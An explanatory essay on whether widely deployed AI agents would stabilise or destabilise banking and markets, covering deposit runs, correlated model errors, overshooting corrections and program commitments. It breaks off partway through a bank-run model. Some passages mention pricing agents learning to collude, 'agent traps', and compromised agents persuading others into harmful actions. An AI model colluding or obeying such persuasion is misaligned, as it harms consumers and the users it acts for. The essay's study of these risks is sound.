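# Whether widely deployed decision-making agents would stabilise or destabilise social and economic systems

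## What it means for agents to stabilise or destabilise a system

A decision-making agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for a person or an organisation. In September 2026, for example, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the US asset manager Apollo, published an essay about agents that compare banks' interest rates and move users' money to the best-paying account. US current accounts pay 0.1 per cent interest on average and savings accounts 0.4 per cent, while newer competitors such as Revolut and Wealthfront pay between 3 and 5 per cent. A household with $10,000 earns about $10 a year in a current account and could earn $300 to $500 elsewhere, according to BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten*. An agent such as Meta's assistant Muse can find the better account, transfer the money and move enough back in time to pay bills.

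This is almost pure gain for one household, but it becomes a problem for banks once millions of households do it. Deposits make up more than 80 per cent of what an average US bank owes, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Bank Depositors Are Becoming More Alert*, and much of that money costs the bank little because depositors leave it where it is. *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from over 900 banks and finds that only 5 to 15 per cent of depositors open a new account in a given year. More accounts are closed because the depositor moves house or dies than because the depositor wants a better rate. A rise of one percentage point in short-term rates lowers the share of inactive depositors by just 0.4 percentage points, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, published under the same title.

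A bank customer's agent could respond to every gap in rates, and perhaps to every rumour. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of this in a November 2026 speech, which Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) covers. Barr is concerned about bank runs, in which each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

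Executives of several large US banks largely dismissed the idea that AI tools that move customers' deposits would raise their deposit costs much, according to CeFPro's *Bank executives push back against AI deposit flight fears*. Analysts at Bank of America expect banks to build AI tools of their own, as Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar* reports. Some banks already block outside agents from customer accounts because, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the industry has no agreed way to verify an agent, check what the customer authorised or settle who is liable. The fears of deposit flight and the bankers' reassurances are both forecasts. Agents could also make banking steadier by withdrawing money from a badly run bank early and gradually, while its managers can still change course.

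Agents stabilise a system if they make it absorb shocks and recover, and destabilise it if they make it amplify shocks, swing more or collapse more often. Which effect a population of agents has depends partly on how they make decisions.

### Three kinds of agent

A fixed-rule agent follows instructions written in advance, such as "move anything above $2,000 into the savings account". It does the same thing in the same situation, whether or not the rule still makes sense.

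A trial-and-error learner works out its own rule. The standard simple version, the Q-learning agent, keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action *a* in each situation *s*: its current estimate of what that action will pay, now and later. After each action it corrects the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the payoff the agent has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best estimate in the table for the new situation, s′. The discount γ makes later payoffs count for less, and α sets how far each experience moves the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. Under modest conditions, a lone Q-learner is guaranteed to find the best course of action. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, point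 out that this guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn at once. Each agent keeps changing the conditions the others are adapting to, and their behaviour can cycle without ever settling.

A language-model agent makes decisions using a large language model, which receives a description of the situation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. Chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also run in loops, but each does one narrow job, whereas a language-model agent can read a bank's terms, a news story and its owner's e-mail. It is also less dependable in some ways, because small changes in the wording of a request can change what it does, and language models sometimes make up answers or misstate how confident they are.

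Owners of all three kinds delegate, giving the agent authority to act within set limits without approving each action. How far delegation should go is disputed. Barr wants banks to verify the customer's consent to each specific action. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. The choice affects stability because requiring customers to confirm every transfer slows a run.

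### Measuring stability

People who call a system stable may mean that it fluctuates little in ordinary times, that it recovers quickly after a shock, or that it rarely collapses and does not fall far when it does. These properties are measured differently, and ecologists have spent decades distinguishing them.

Ordinary swings are the easiest to measure. An analyst takes a price, or a bank's total deposits, over many quiet months and calculates how widely it varies. Recovery can be measured only after a shock. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) gives one common measure from ecology, the time a system takes to return to near-normal, and adds that a system may settle into a different state from the one it left. A bank that survives a run with half its customers has recovered only in the looser sense of settling into a new state. As *Resilience, reactivity and variability* (2015) explains,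 ordinary swings reflect continual disturbances, while the theory of recovery deals with a single shock, so a system that does well on one measure may not do well on the other.

Rare collapses are the hardest to measure because there are so few cases to study. Researchers who cannot wait for a collapse sometimes estimate how far the system is from the threshold at which one would begin. The ecologist C. S. Holling had survival without collapse in mind in 1973 when he defined resilience as the persistence of a system and its ability to absorb change, a definition that *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) quotes.

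A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Network resilience* (2020) gives the example of commercial fisheries in the Great Lakes, which varied little from year to year but were easily disrupted by human activity. Pest populations, by contrast, vary enormously and are very hard to get rid of.

Savings agents could produce the same split. Suppose a bank loses 2 per cent of its deposits when a rival raises its rate, and then matches that rate. Human savers would hardly notice, and the money would take a year to come back. Agents would return it within days. Now suppose a false rumour spreads that the bank is failing. Human savers might move 5 per cent of deposits before the bank could respond, whereas agents might move 40 per cent that afternoon and force it to close. These figures are invented, but there is evidence for the trade-off. Egan and colleagues estimate that depositors'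 sleepiness, or failure to react, significantly lowered banks' probability of default during the turmoil of 2023. Their data describe human depositors, so they don't show how well agents would tell a weak bank from a sound one.

A stable outcome can still be bad for some people in it. NBER's *Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors* reports that inattentive, or "sleepy", depositors forgo large sums. Egan and colleagues attribute to sleepiness 57 per cent of the average value of a bank's deposit business, meaning the future profits it can expect from deposits. Savers fund part of the banks' stability through the interest they lose. A market is also stable when all sellers keep their prices high, but customers pay more.

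### How individual decisions add up

Negative feedback shrinks a deviation. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold, and traders who buy what has become too cheap push its price back up. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when falling prices lead traders to sell, which pushes prices down further. Hammond and colleagues describe how two simple pricing programs on Amazon in 2011 kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

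Negative feedback can destabilise a system if it is too strong. Suppose a price is $10 too high, and in each period traders' responses move it back by *g* times the gap, so that the next gap is (1 − *g*) times the last. With *g* = 0.5, the gap shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5. With *g* = 1.5, the price overshoots, but the gap still shrinks, from 10 to −5 to 2.5. With *g* = 2.5, each correction leaves a larger gap than the one before, and the sequence runs 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75. Because *g* is the combined response of everyone in the market, a program that is harmless when a few people run it can cause growing swings when many do, unless each copy responds more gently.

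Economists also ask how one person's best action depends on what others do. Strategic substitutes are actions that become less rewarding as more people take them, such as choosing the emptier road. Such actions tend to spread people out, though drivers who all switch roads at once will move the jam. Strategic complements become more rewarding as more people take them, and the classic example is withdrawing money from a failing bank.

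For example, suppose a bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each, $20,000 in cash, and $85,000 in loans that would sell for only half their value in a hurry. If everyone is patient, the bank can pay everyone. The first 20 withdrawals come out of cash. After that, each $1,000 withdrawn costs the bank $2,000 in loans, and from the 26th withdrawal its remaining assets no longer cover its remaining deposits. It can pay 62 people in full before the money runs out. A depositor who expects few withdrawals loses nothing by staying, but one who expects 70 has reason to withdraw before the others. Either expectation, if all depositors share it, leads them to act in a way that confirms it. This is the core of the standard theory of bank runs, developed by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig.

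Correlated errors are mistakes that many agents make in the same direction at the same time. Suppose each of the bank's 100 depositors has an agent with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that the bank is about to fail. On average, five agents withdraw by mistake, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the chance that 26 or more withdraw is less than one in a hundred billion. If all the agents run on the same model and err together, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 withdraw.

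Adding more agents does not cure this. If each errs with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the share that err among *n* agents is

p(1 − p) [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ]

As *n* grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero and ρ remains. This differs from herding, in which people follow what others do instead of using their own information, because none of these agents copies another. Hammond and colleagues expect ρ to be a practical concern because a few companies build the most capable models, and those models share much of their training data.

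### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal and still fail to act together. To illustrate this, they trained one model on US driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although each model followed a good rule, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

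Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without making the others worse off. One example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers' programs learn to keep prices high.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Hammond and colleagues mention the deposit run under conflict, as a case where self-interest and the common good diverge. But a run on a sound bank also looks like miscoordination, since every depositor would prefer that nobody ran and has no reason to run if the others leave their money in. The categories also do not line up with the measures of stability, since collusion may be extremely steady. The catalogue covers failures and, by its own account, almost entirely leaves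 out the benefits of such systems, so it cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the failures.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show that an outcome is possible and what it depends on. The example of the bank with 100 depositors shows that a sound bank can fail and at what point trouble starts, but not how often real agents would misjudge a bank.

Experiments can begin to fill that gap. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) places fifteen depositors at one bank for twelve rounds and records who withdraws. A researcher can change one feature of the set-up, hold the rest fixed and attribute any difference to the change. This does not establish how often the same thing would happen at a real bank, and Hammond and colleagues note that a simulation realistic enough to trust may be too complex to analyse. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) proposes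 a more modest test, which is that the simulated behaviour should bear on real decisions and data should be able to prove it wrong. Experiments with people are also needed, because a run among agents is evidence against agents only if people in the same position would have run less.

Evidence from automated systems already in use involves real money and real consequences, but it lacks a control group. Automation usually arrived alongside faster networks, new rules and new competitors, so its effects are hard to separate from theirs. Surveys and official judgements show who uses agents and for what, and supervisors can see data that researchers cannot. However, supervisors often warn about uses of agents that are not yet common. Breeden thinks that agents reacting alike could amplify market stress, but also cites evidence that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work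 such as research.

Most of the long record comes from older systems, which were narrower than newer agents, so it is a limited guide to how newer agents would behave. The pricing programs on Amazon could not recognise that no textbook is worth $24 million. A language-model agent might well have stopped raising the price, but its breadth also lets it act on a rumour that an older program could not have read.

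The users also differ, since trading firms employ staff to watch their programs and few households will watch a savings agent. So do the safeguards. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a large price move, and Breeden raises the possibility of something similar for AI agents. Bank customers have deposit insurance, which gives many of them less reason to rush to withdraw their money. An older case is a good guide where the outcome depended on speed or on many programs reacting to one signal, since newer agents can share both traits, but a poor one where the outcome depended on information the program could not interpret.

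## The case in theory for better coordination

Savings agents are useful because they do work that most people put off, at almost no cost. The hopeful case for agents begins with the argument that they could lower transaction costs, the time and money spent finding, agreeing and enforcing a deal. Two other arguments are usually made alongside it. Agents that spot a wrong price should move it back towards the right one by trading, and agents may be able to make binding promises where people cannot.

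### Cheaper search and bargaining

Suppose a homeowner would pay up to $300 for a repair that a plumber would do for $250. The job would create $50 of value. But if finding each other, agreeing terms and checking the work would take $70 worth of their time, the repair won't happen. Agents that cut this cost to $5 would make the job worthwhile, leaving $45 for the two of them to share.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that costs of this kind help determine whether firms make things themselves or buy them from others. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply the idea to agents in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). They expect agents to make many new deals possible and to improve deals that would happen anyway, because an agent can compare thousands of options where a person looks at a handful. An agent can also take longer to bargain, because its time uses only computing power. It could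 start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental, and hold many such negotiations at once. Firms that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers pick the wrong contract for their usage, would lose some of that income.

All of this makes markets more efficient, but whether it makes them more stable depends on what people are searching for. If a supplier's factory burns down, buyers whose agents find a replacement within minutes are barely disrupted. As the most popular replacement fills up, its prices and delivery times rise, and agents spread the remaining orders among suppliers with spare capacity. Economists call choices like this strategic substitutes, because each buyer who chooses a supplier makes it less attractive to the others. Withdrawing money from a weak bank is a strategic complement, since each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason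 to withdraw, and agents that find alternatives faster would also move deposits out sooner.

Di Maggio (2015), in *Market Turmoil and Destabilizing Speculation*, finds a similar danger in a model of a financial market where investors have to search for someone to trade with. After a shock that raises uncertainty, some investors sell as prices fall, hoping to buy back more cheaply, although the asset's payments have not changed. Price swings are more severe when the search is easier. Di Maggio attributes this to strategic complements, since selling is more profitable when an investor expects others to follow the same strategy. In such a market, the difficulty of finding a buyer limits price swings, and agents would remove that difficulty.

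An agent also has to know what its owner wants. This is fairly easy when the owner is selling a house, since most sellers care about price and speed. Buyers care about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things, and few could list them all, so their agents will make mistakes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, gives conditions under which prices still reflect what people want despite such mistakes. Each buyer must be small relative to the market, and the agents' mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. Individual buyers still end up with some of the wrong things. Prices may become distorted if many agents lean towards the same marketplace or someone manipulates their choices.

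Even unbiased mistakes by agents can harm the people they represent. In the September 2025 version of the survey, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which "AI clones" look for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an infinite population, but each represents its owner slightly wrongly. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on their clones. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on Shahidi and colleagues, warns against holding agents to too high a standard, because people are often vague about their own preferences. Rothschild argues that a fair test would compare an agent's results with what its owner would have managed alone.

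Making it easier to search can also harm others. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and there are 100 vacancies. When an application takes an evening, each person applies for five jobs, and each employer receives 50 applications, mostly from people who really want the job. With agents, everyone can apply for all 100 jobs, so each employer receives 1,000 applications. An employer with time to read 50 now reads one in twenty, and an application no longer shows that the applicant is interested. No applicant gains by being the only one to apply for fewer jobs. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion and point to reports that AI-written applications are already overwhelming employers.

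They expect platforms to respond by restoring some of the cost, for example by charging people for each post. Cloudflare, a company that helps websites manage traffic, already lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. A more ambitious remedy would replace the flood of applications with a central matching procedure. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, all applicants apply to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant and rejects the others, who then try their next choice, until the rejections stop. In the resulting match, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got, so no pair has reason to abandon the match. People rarely use the procedure because it requires long rankings, which are tedious to compile. Agents could compile them, though judging by Liang's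 model, small errors in the rankings could undo much of the gain.

Sellers and platforms will also adapt. Price differences between sellers largely persisted on the internet, though many economists had expected easy comparison to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues think firms may make their prices harder to compare as agents get better at comparing them. Rothschild adds that large platforms could stop agents from communicating outside their own systems, which would keep switching difficult and preserve the platforms' power.

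### Trading against wrong prices

Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $100. An agent that buys it at $90 and sells it at $110 makes a profit, and both trades provide negative feedback by pushing the price towards $100.

Milton Friedman made the best-known version of this argument in a 1953 essay defending exchange rates that governments allow to move freely. One objection was that speculators, who trade to profit from price changes, would make such rates swing wildly. Friedman replied that speculators could generally do this only by selling a currency when it was cheap and buying it when it was expensive, which would lose them money. If Friedman is right, competition should favour stabilising agents, because owners will drop the ones that make losses. Tavlas (2023) points out in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969* that the essay offered no empirical evidence.

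Hart and Kreps (1986), in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, identify a gap in the logic. Speculators make money by buying before a price rises, and a price that is about to rise need not be low. Their example is a market for a crop such as wheat:

- Each period brings 100 fresh units. Consumers normally pay $10 a unit, but the price falls to $9 if they have to absorb 130 units.
- In one period out of 100, demand is so strong that the price is $1,000.
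- A warning always comes before such a period, but nine out of ten warnings are false.
- Speculators can store up to 50 units for one period, and 40 per cent of what they store is lost.

After a warning, storing wheat is very profitable on average. Each unit bought for $10 leaves 0.6 of a unit to sell, with a 10 per cent chance of a price of $1,000, so the expected revenue is about $65 per unit bought. Speculators therefore buy 50 units. The price stays at $10 because consumers are willing to buy less at that price. Nine times out of ten, the great demand never comes. Unless there is a new warning, the speculators then sell their remaining 30 units on top of the fresh 100, and the price falls to $9.

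Without speculators, the price is always $10 or $1,000. With them, it also falls to $9 about 8 per cent of the time and still peaks at $1,000. Yet every speculator is rational, uses all the available information and makes money on average.

Hart and Kreps acknowledge that they built the example to make the point as starkly as possible. With more ordinary demand, the stored wheat would lower the peaks. They think speculation may well smooth large changes but add more small swings with no visible cause.

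Better forecasting does not reliably stabilise prices. Hart and Kreps prove that speculation cannot make the lowest price lower if demand varies independently from period to period and speculators know nothing about future demand. The same holds if speculators can see the whole future, and very nearly holds if they can see far enough ahead. But speculators who can see only a few periods ahead may destabilise the price, even if their forecasts are perfectly accurate. Agents that forecast somewhat better than people could therefore make a market less stable.

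In other models, the effect of speculation depends on the kind of shock and on who else is trading. In Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, speculators steady an exchange rate when changes in money supply growth are temporary, because they buy the weak currency in the expectation that it will recover. When such changes persist, they buy strong currencies and sell weak ones, which adds to the swings. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that speculators may also push a price above its expected value if other traders buy whatever has been rising. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) extends this result. Adding speculators can also make prices less informative to existing traders, according to *Informational Externalities and Welfare-Reducing Speculation*.

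These results show where Friedman's argument applies. An agent that estimates value buys at $90 because the share is worth $100. An agent that predicts prices may buy the same share at $110 because it expects the price to reach $120. Both can profit, but only the first reliably corrects pricing errors. Which effect dominates in practice has to be judged from the record of algorithmic trading, including its measured effects on liquidity.

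Steadier prices are not always better for people, either. In the wheat example, consumers gain from the occasional $9 price, while growers may lose. Banerjee, Jagannathan and Wang, in a later paper also called *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, similarly find that consumers gain and sellers lose when a single speculator with storage can move the price.

### Promises that software can keep

Suppose two investment funds, A and B, each hold a large amount of the same bond, whose price is falling. Each must choose between selling slowly and selling it all at once. The table shows their proceeds in millions of dollars, with A's first.

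| | B sells slowly | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A dumps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each fund earns $1 million more by dumping than by selling slowly, whatever the other does. Both therefore dump and make $1 million each, although each would have made $3 million if both had sold slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to sell slowly does not help, because a fund still earns more by dumping even if the other believes its promise.

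The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the outcome can change if each side submits a program that can read the other side's program before acting. Hadfield and Koh cite this result as an example of how agents could make commitments unavailable to people. In this case, each fund could submit the following program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, sell slowly. Otherwise, dump.*

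If both funds submit this program, the texts match, both sell slowly and each gets $3 million. If A switches to a program that always dumps, B's program detects that the texts differ and dumps too, so A gets $1 million. If A switches to a different program that sells slowly, B's program still dumps and A gets nothing. Neither fund can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium. The promise to sell slowly holds because a fund could break it only by submitting a different program, and the other fund's program would respond to the difference before either fund sold anything.

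Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. It is also an equilibrium for both funds to submit programs that always dump, since neither can gain by switching alone. The matching rule is brittle too, because one extra space in one program's text makes cooperation fail.

A more robust program would simulate the other and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, but a small element of chance can fix this. Suppose each sells slowly without checking 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. The chain of simulations eventually reaches a run that sells slowly without checking, and every program in the chain copies it. A fund that always dumps would find such a program selling slowly only 5 per cent of the time and would earn $1.15 million on average, far less than $3 million.

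Reading a program is useful only if readers can tell from its text what it will do, as they can with short fixed rules. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers, and Hadfield and Koh stress that its goals remain opaque. Each side also needs proof that the program it has read is the one that will run. It might be more practical to have a language model bargain and a simple program that both sides can check enforce the agreement. Hadfield and Koh also mention work in which trial-and-error learners cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other. Researchers have also tested commitment among depositors in experiments on bank runs.

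The same ability to commit can also be used to make threats. Suppose a buyer values a machine at $100,000 and the seller would accept $60,000, leaving $40,000 to divide. If the buyer programs an agent to reject any deal that gives the buyer less than $30,000 of this, a flexible seller should accept the remaining $10,000. The seller has the same incentive to program a stubborn agent. If both do so before learning what the other has done, their demands total $60,000, which is more than the $40,000 available, and there is no deal. Hadfield and Koh warn that such a contest could become a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from trade.

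Commitment can also help sellers to collude. If "sell slowly" in the table becomes "keep the price high" and "dump" becomes "undercut the rival", the same program that prevented a fire sale stops the sellers from competing on price. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a company could sell agents to rival firms because those agents are good at keeping prices high. Pricing programs may also learn to keep prices high without an explicit commitment.

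### Designed and unplanned agent markets

Since each of these mechanisms can do harm as well as good, some researchers want to design the markets in which agents meet. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be deliberate or accidental, and the more permeable it is, the more easily trouble inside it can spread to the rest of the economy. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think the world is on course for a sandbox economy that is accidental, vast and highly permeable.

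They fear that such a market could suffer something like the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices, and that the damage would spread to people and firms outside the market. They also expect the market to widen inequality. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their owners, and agents may negotiate far more often than people do, so small advantages could add up and let the winners afford still better agents. Fraudsters might also build "agent traps", websites or messages designed to trick agents into spending money or revealing secrets.

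Their main proposal for making such a market fairer draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user's agent would receive the same amount of a special currency and bid for shared resources, such as computing power or access to data. Suppose two users want the same hotel room, and their agents start with 100 credits each. The first user wants the room much more, so the first agent pays the second agent 30 credits to give it up. The second agent then has 130 credits to spend on something its user cares about more. The allocation is fair in Dworkin's sense if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

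A separate currency could also limit the damage from a crash, because a collapse in its value would not directly wipe out anyone's bank balance. For oversight, Tomašev and colleagues propose automated monitors that flag suspicious activity and a second automated layer that can pause transactions while it gathers evidence. People would decide only the hardest or most important cases. The monitors would need to fail in different ways from the agents they watch, since a monitor running on the same model as an agent could miss that agent's mistakes.

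The firebreak also limits what agents can do. An agent that cannot spend real money cannot book a hotel, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless. Each link that lets agents exchange credits for dollars makes the market more useful but lets more trouble spread between it and the wider economy. No single company or government controls how many of these links appear, and each firm may gain from adding one even if everyone would be safer with fewer. Equal budgets do not make agents equally skilled, so a better agent may still get more for its 100 credits. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials with limited tasks, such as running a university campus's energy grid or sharing water among farms, before anyone relies on such markets more widely.

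## The case in theory for new fragility

Hadfield and Koh's result that prices can withstand agents' mistakes holds only if those mistakes are independent. Agents that run on the same model make correlated mistakes, so a market loses much of the protection it usually gets from having many participants. Even accurate agents will push a wrong price past the right level if too many of them correct it at once. If they can withdraw money faster than people can, they may also cause the failure of a bank that would otherwise have survived.

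### Errors that do not average out

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth, and its price settles at the average of their estimates. Each agent's error has variance σ², which measures how widely the error scatters around zero. Any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. Averaging combines N variances of σ² with N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² and divides the total by N². The variance of the average error is therefore

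(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This is the earlier formula for agents that wrongly withdraw deposits, with σ² in place of p(1 − p). Again only the first term shrinks as N grows, which leaves ρσ² as a floor. With σ² = 1, the results are:

| Number of agents | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Shared errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 + 0.5 = 0.5005 |

Going from 10 agents to 1,000 cuts the variance of their average error by 99 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 9 per cent if the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.5. With that correlation, the 1,000 agents together are about as accurate as two independent ones.

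A market of agents could still be more accurate than a market of people. People also share errors because they read the same news and follow the same advisers. If their individual errors had a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.2, the floor would be 0.8, which is worse than the agents' 0.5. The comparison depends on the product ρσ², and experiments with AI traders can measure how correlated different models' errors are.

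Variance also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are, so Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. Suppose each agent loses $100 in one period out of 100. If the losses are independent, a very large group loses about $1 per agent in every period. If a flaw in a shared model makes all the agents lose at once, the long-run average is still $1, but the worst 5 per cent of periods average $20 per agent, however many agents there are.

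Using different models would solve the problem in this example, but Nagaraj and Lee prove that it is not always enough. Suppose the agents share no model but react to each other. Each agent's own mistakes cost $1 on average, and it also takes on a fraction λ of its peers' average loss. The average loss L then satisfies L = 1 + λL, so L = 1/(1 − λ). If λ stays at 0.5, the loss is $2, which is larger than before but no less predictable, because the independent mistakes still average out. But if agents copy each other more under stress, and λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss jumps to $10 for the whole group at once.

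Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that λ rises under stress, and they know of no experiment that has tested this. Their proposed remedy is to divide the agents into groups that face separate conditions, which is hard when a whole market is in turmoil.

Agents that read each other's messages can also spread a fault. Suppose each compromised agent infects 0.8 others on average through shared passwords and software. The outbreak dies out, because each generation is smaller than the last. Now suppose each compromised agent also persuades 0.4 others on average to take the same harmful action by sending a convincing request. If the persuaded agents go on to spread the fault by both routes, the two numbers add up to 1.2 and an outbreak can grow. In a large population, it has about a 31 per cent chance of taking off, and if it does, it reaches about 31 per cent of the agents. A security team that checked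 only the software links would have thought the system safe. If persuaded agents do not spread the fault by both routes, the numbers cannot be added, and the outbreak would die out because the larger one, 0.8, is below 1.

Firms could reduce shared errors by choosing different models, but each may prefer what the others use. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models financial institutions for which relying on AI becomes more attractive as others do it. When many traders act on the same prediction, their trades help to make it come true. Managers are also less likely to lose their jobs over a mistake if everyone else made it too. The model further assumes that similar strategies become cheaper to carry out as more AI traders use them. That is doubtful in a sell-off, when they would all be looking for the same buyers.

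If these pressures are strong enough, every institution adopts AI and none gains by giving it up, even though a more varied market could make some better off and nobody worse off. This result holds only if managers' fear for their careers exceeds a certain threshold, which is not known for any real market.

A bank can choose its own model but not those of its rivals or customers. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation can control. The difficulty is greatest on public networks with no central authority, where many customers' agents would deal with their banks.

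### Corrections that overshoot

Extending the earlier example of an overshooting price shows how many users it takes to cause growing swings. Suppose a price is $100 above fundamental value. A share *s* of traders use agents that respond to the gap with strength *g*, and nobody else responds. If *d* is the gap in this period, the gap in the next is

(1 − sg)d

With *g* = 4, the same agent has very different effects at different levels of adoption:

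| Share using the agent | sg | Gap over three periods ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 100, 60, 36 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 100, −60, 36 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 100, −140, 196 |

At first, the gap closes faster as more traders use the agent. At 25 per cent, the agents close the whole gap in one step. At 40 per cent they overshoot, but the gap still shrinks as fast as it did at 10 per cent. Beyond 50 per cent, where *sg* passes 2, the gap grows. A developer who tested the agent with 10 per cent of traders would have seen only the gap shrinking smoothly.

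Old information lowers the limit. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, restates a result from work by Simon Levin and Robert May. If agents act on readings that are *k* periods old, the gap dies away only when

0 < sg < 2 cos( kπ / (2k + 1) )

The limit is 2 with fresh readings (*k* = 0), 1 with readings one period old, and about 0.62 with readings two periods old. For agents with *g* = 4, the highest safe share of users falls from 50 per cent to 25 and then to about 15.

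At a share of exactly 25 per cent, agents with fresh readings close the gap at once. If their readings are one period old, they remove the $100 in the first period, still see a gap of $100 in the second, and remove another $100. The gap then runs 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100, and the cycle repeats forever. Acting faster does not necessarily prevent this, because the cycle depends on the age of the reading relative to the time between actions. An agent that trades every second on prices a second old has the same problem as one that trades every day on yesterday's prices.

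Variety in reaction times can help keep a system stable. Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, study a similar equation in continuous time. They prove that if a system is stable when every response has the same delay, it is also stable when delays vary around the same average. Human traders' reaction times vary naturally, but those of copies of one agent that check the same price feed on a fixed schedule may not. Developers could restore some of the variety by adding random delays.

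These figures illustrate a possibility and do not describe any real market. The model assumes that the agents never adjust their strength, always respond in proportion to the gap and have nobody trading against them. Friedman's argument about speculators who lose money is also partly reassuring. If the price moves smoothly while the agents sell, their average selling price is halfway between the starting and ending prices. That average is $20 above fundamental value at a 40 per cent share, so the agents profit, but $20 below it at 60 per cent, so they lose money. Owners would therefore have a reason to restrain their agents once the swings began to grow, though the swings could do damage first. Traffic and electricity demand are good places to look for such oscillations, because many devices there respond to one shared signal.

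### Faster exits and sharper runs

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model how agents could change a run. Each investor must choose whether to stay or run. Staying costs *c*, for example to finance a position, and brings in *b* if there is no crisis. Running pays nothing either way. With *b* = $10 and *c* = $4, the payoffs are:

| | No crisis | Crisis |
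|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | $6 | −$4 |
| **Run** | $0 | $0 |

An investor should stay if the chance of avoiding a crisis is above *c/b*, here 40 per cent. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who leave reaches θ, the strength of the system. For example, a system with θ = 0.3 fails once 30 per cent have left.

Each investor receives a private signal of θ, with some error, and runs if the signal falls below a cut-off. To an investor whose signal is exactly at the cut-off, every rank among the investors' signals is equally likely. Investors with lower signals run, so to this investor the share running is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If everyone who runs gets out, the chance that this share stays below θ is θ. The investor at the cut-off is therefore undecided when θ = *c/b* = 0.4. This is the threshold, θ*, and any weaker system suffers a run.

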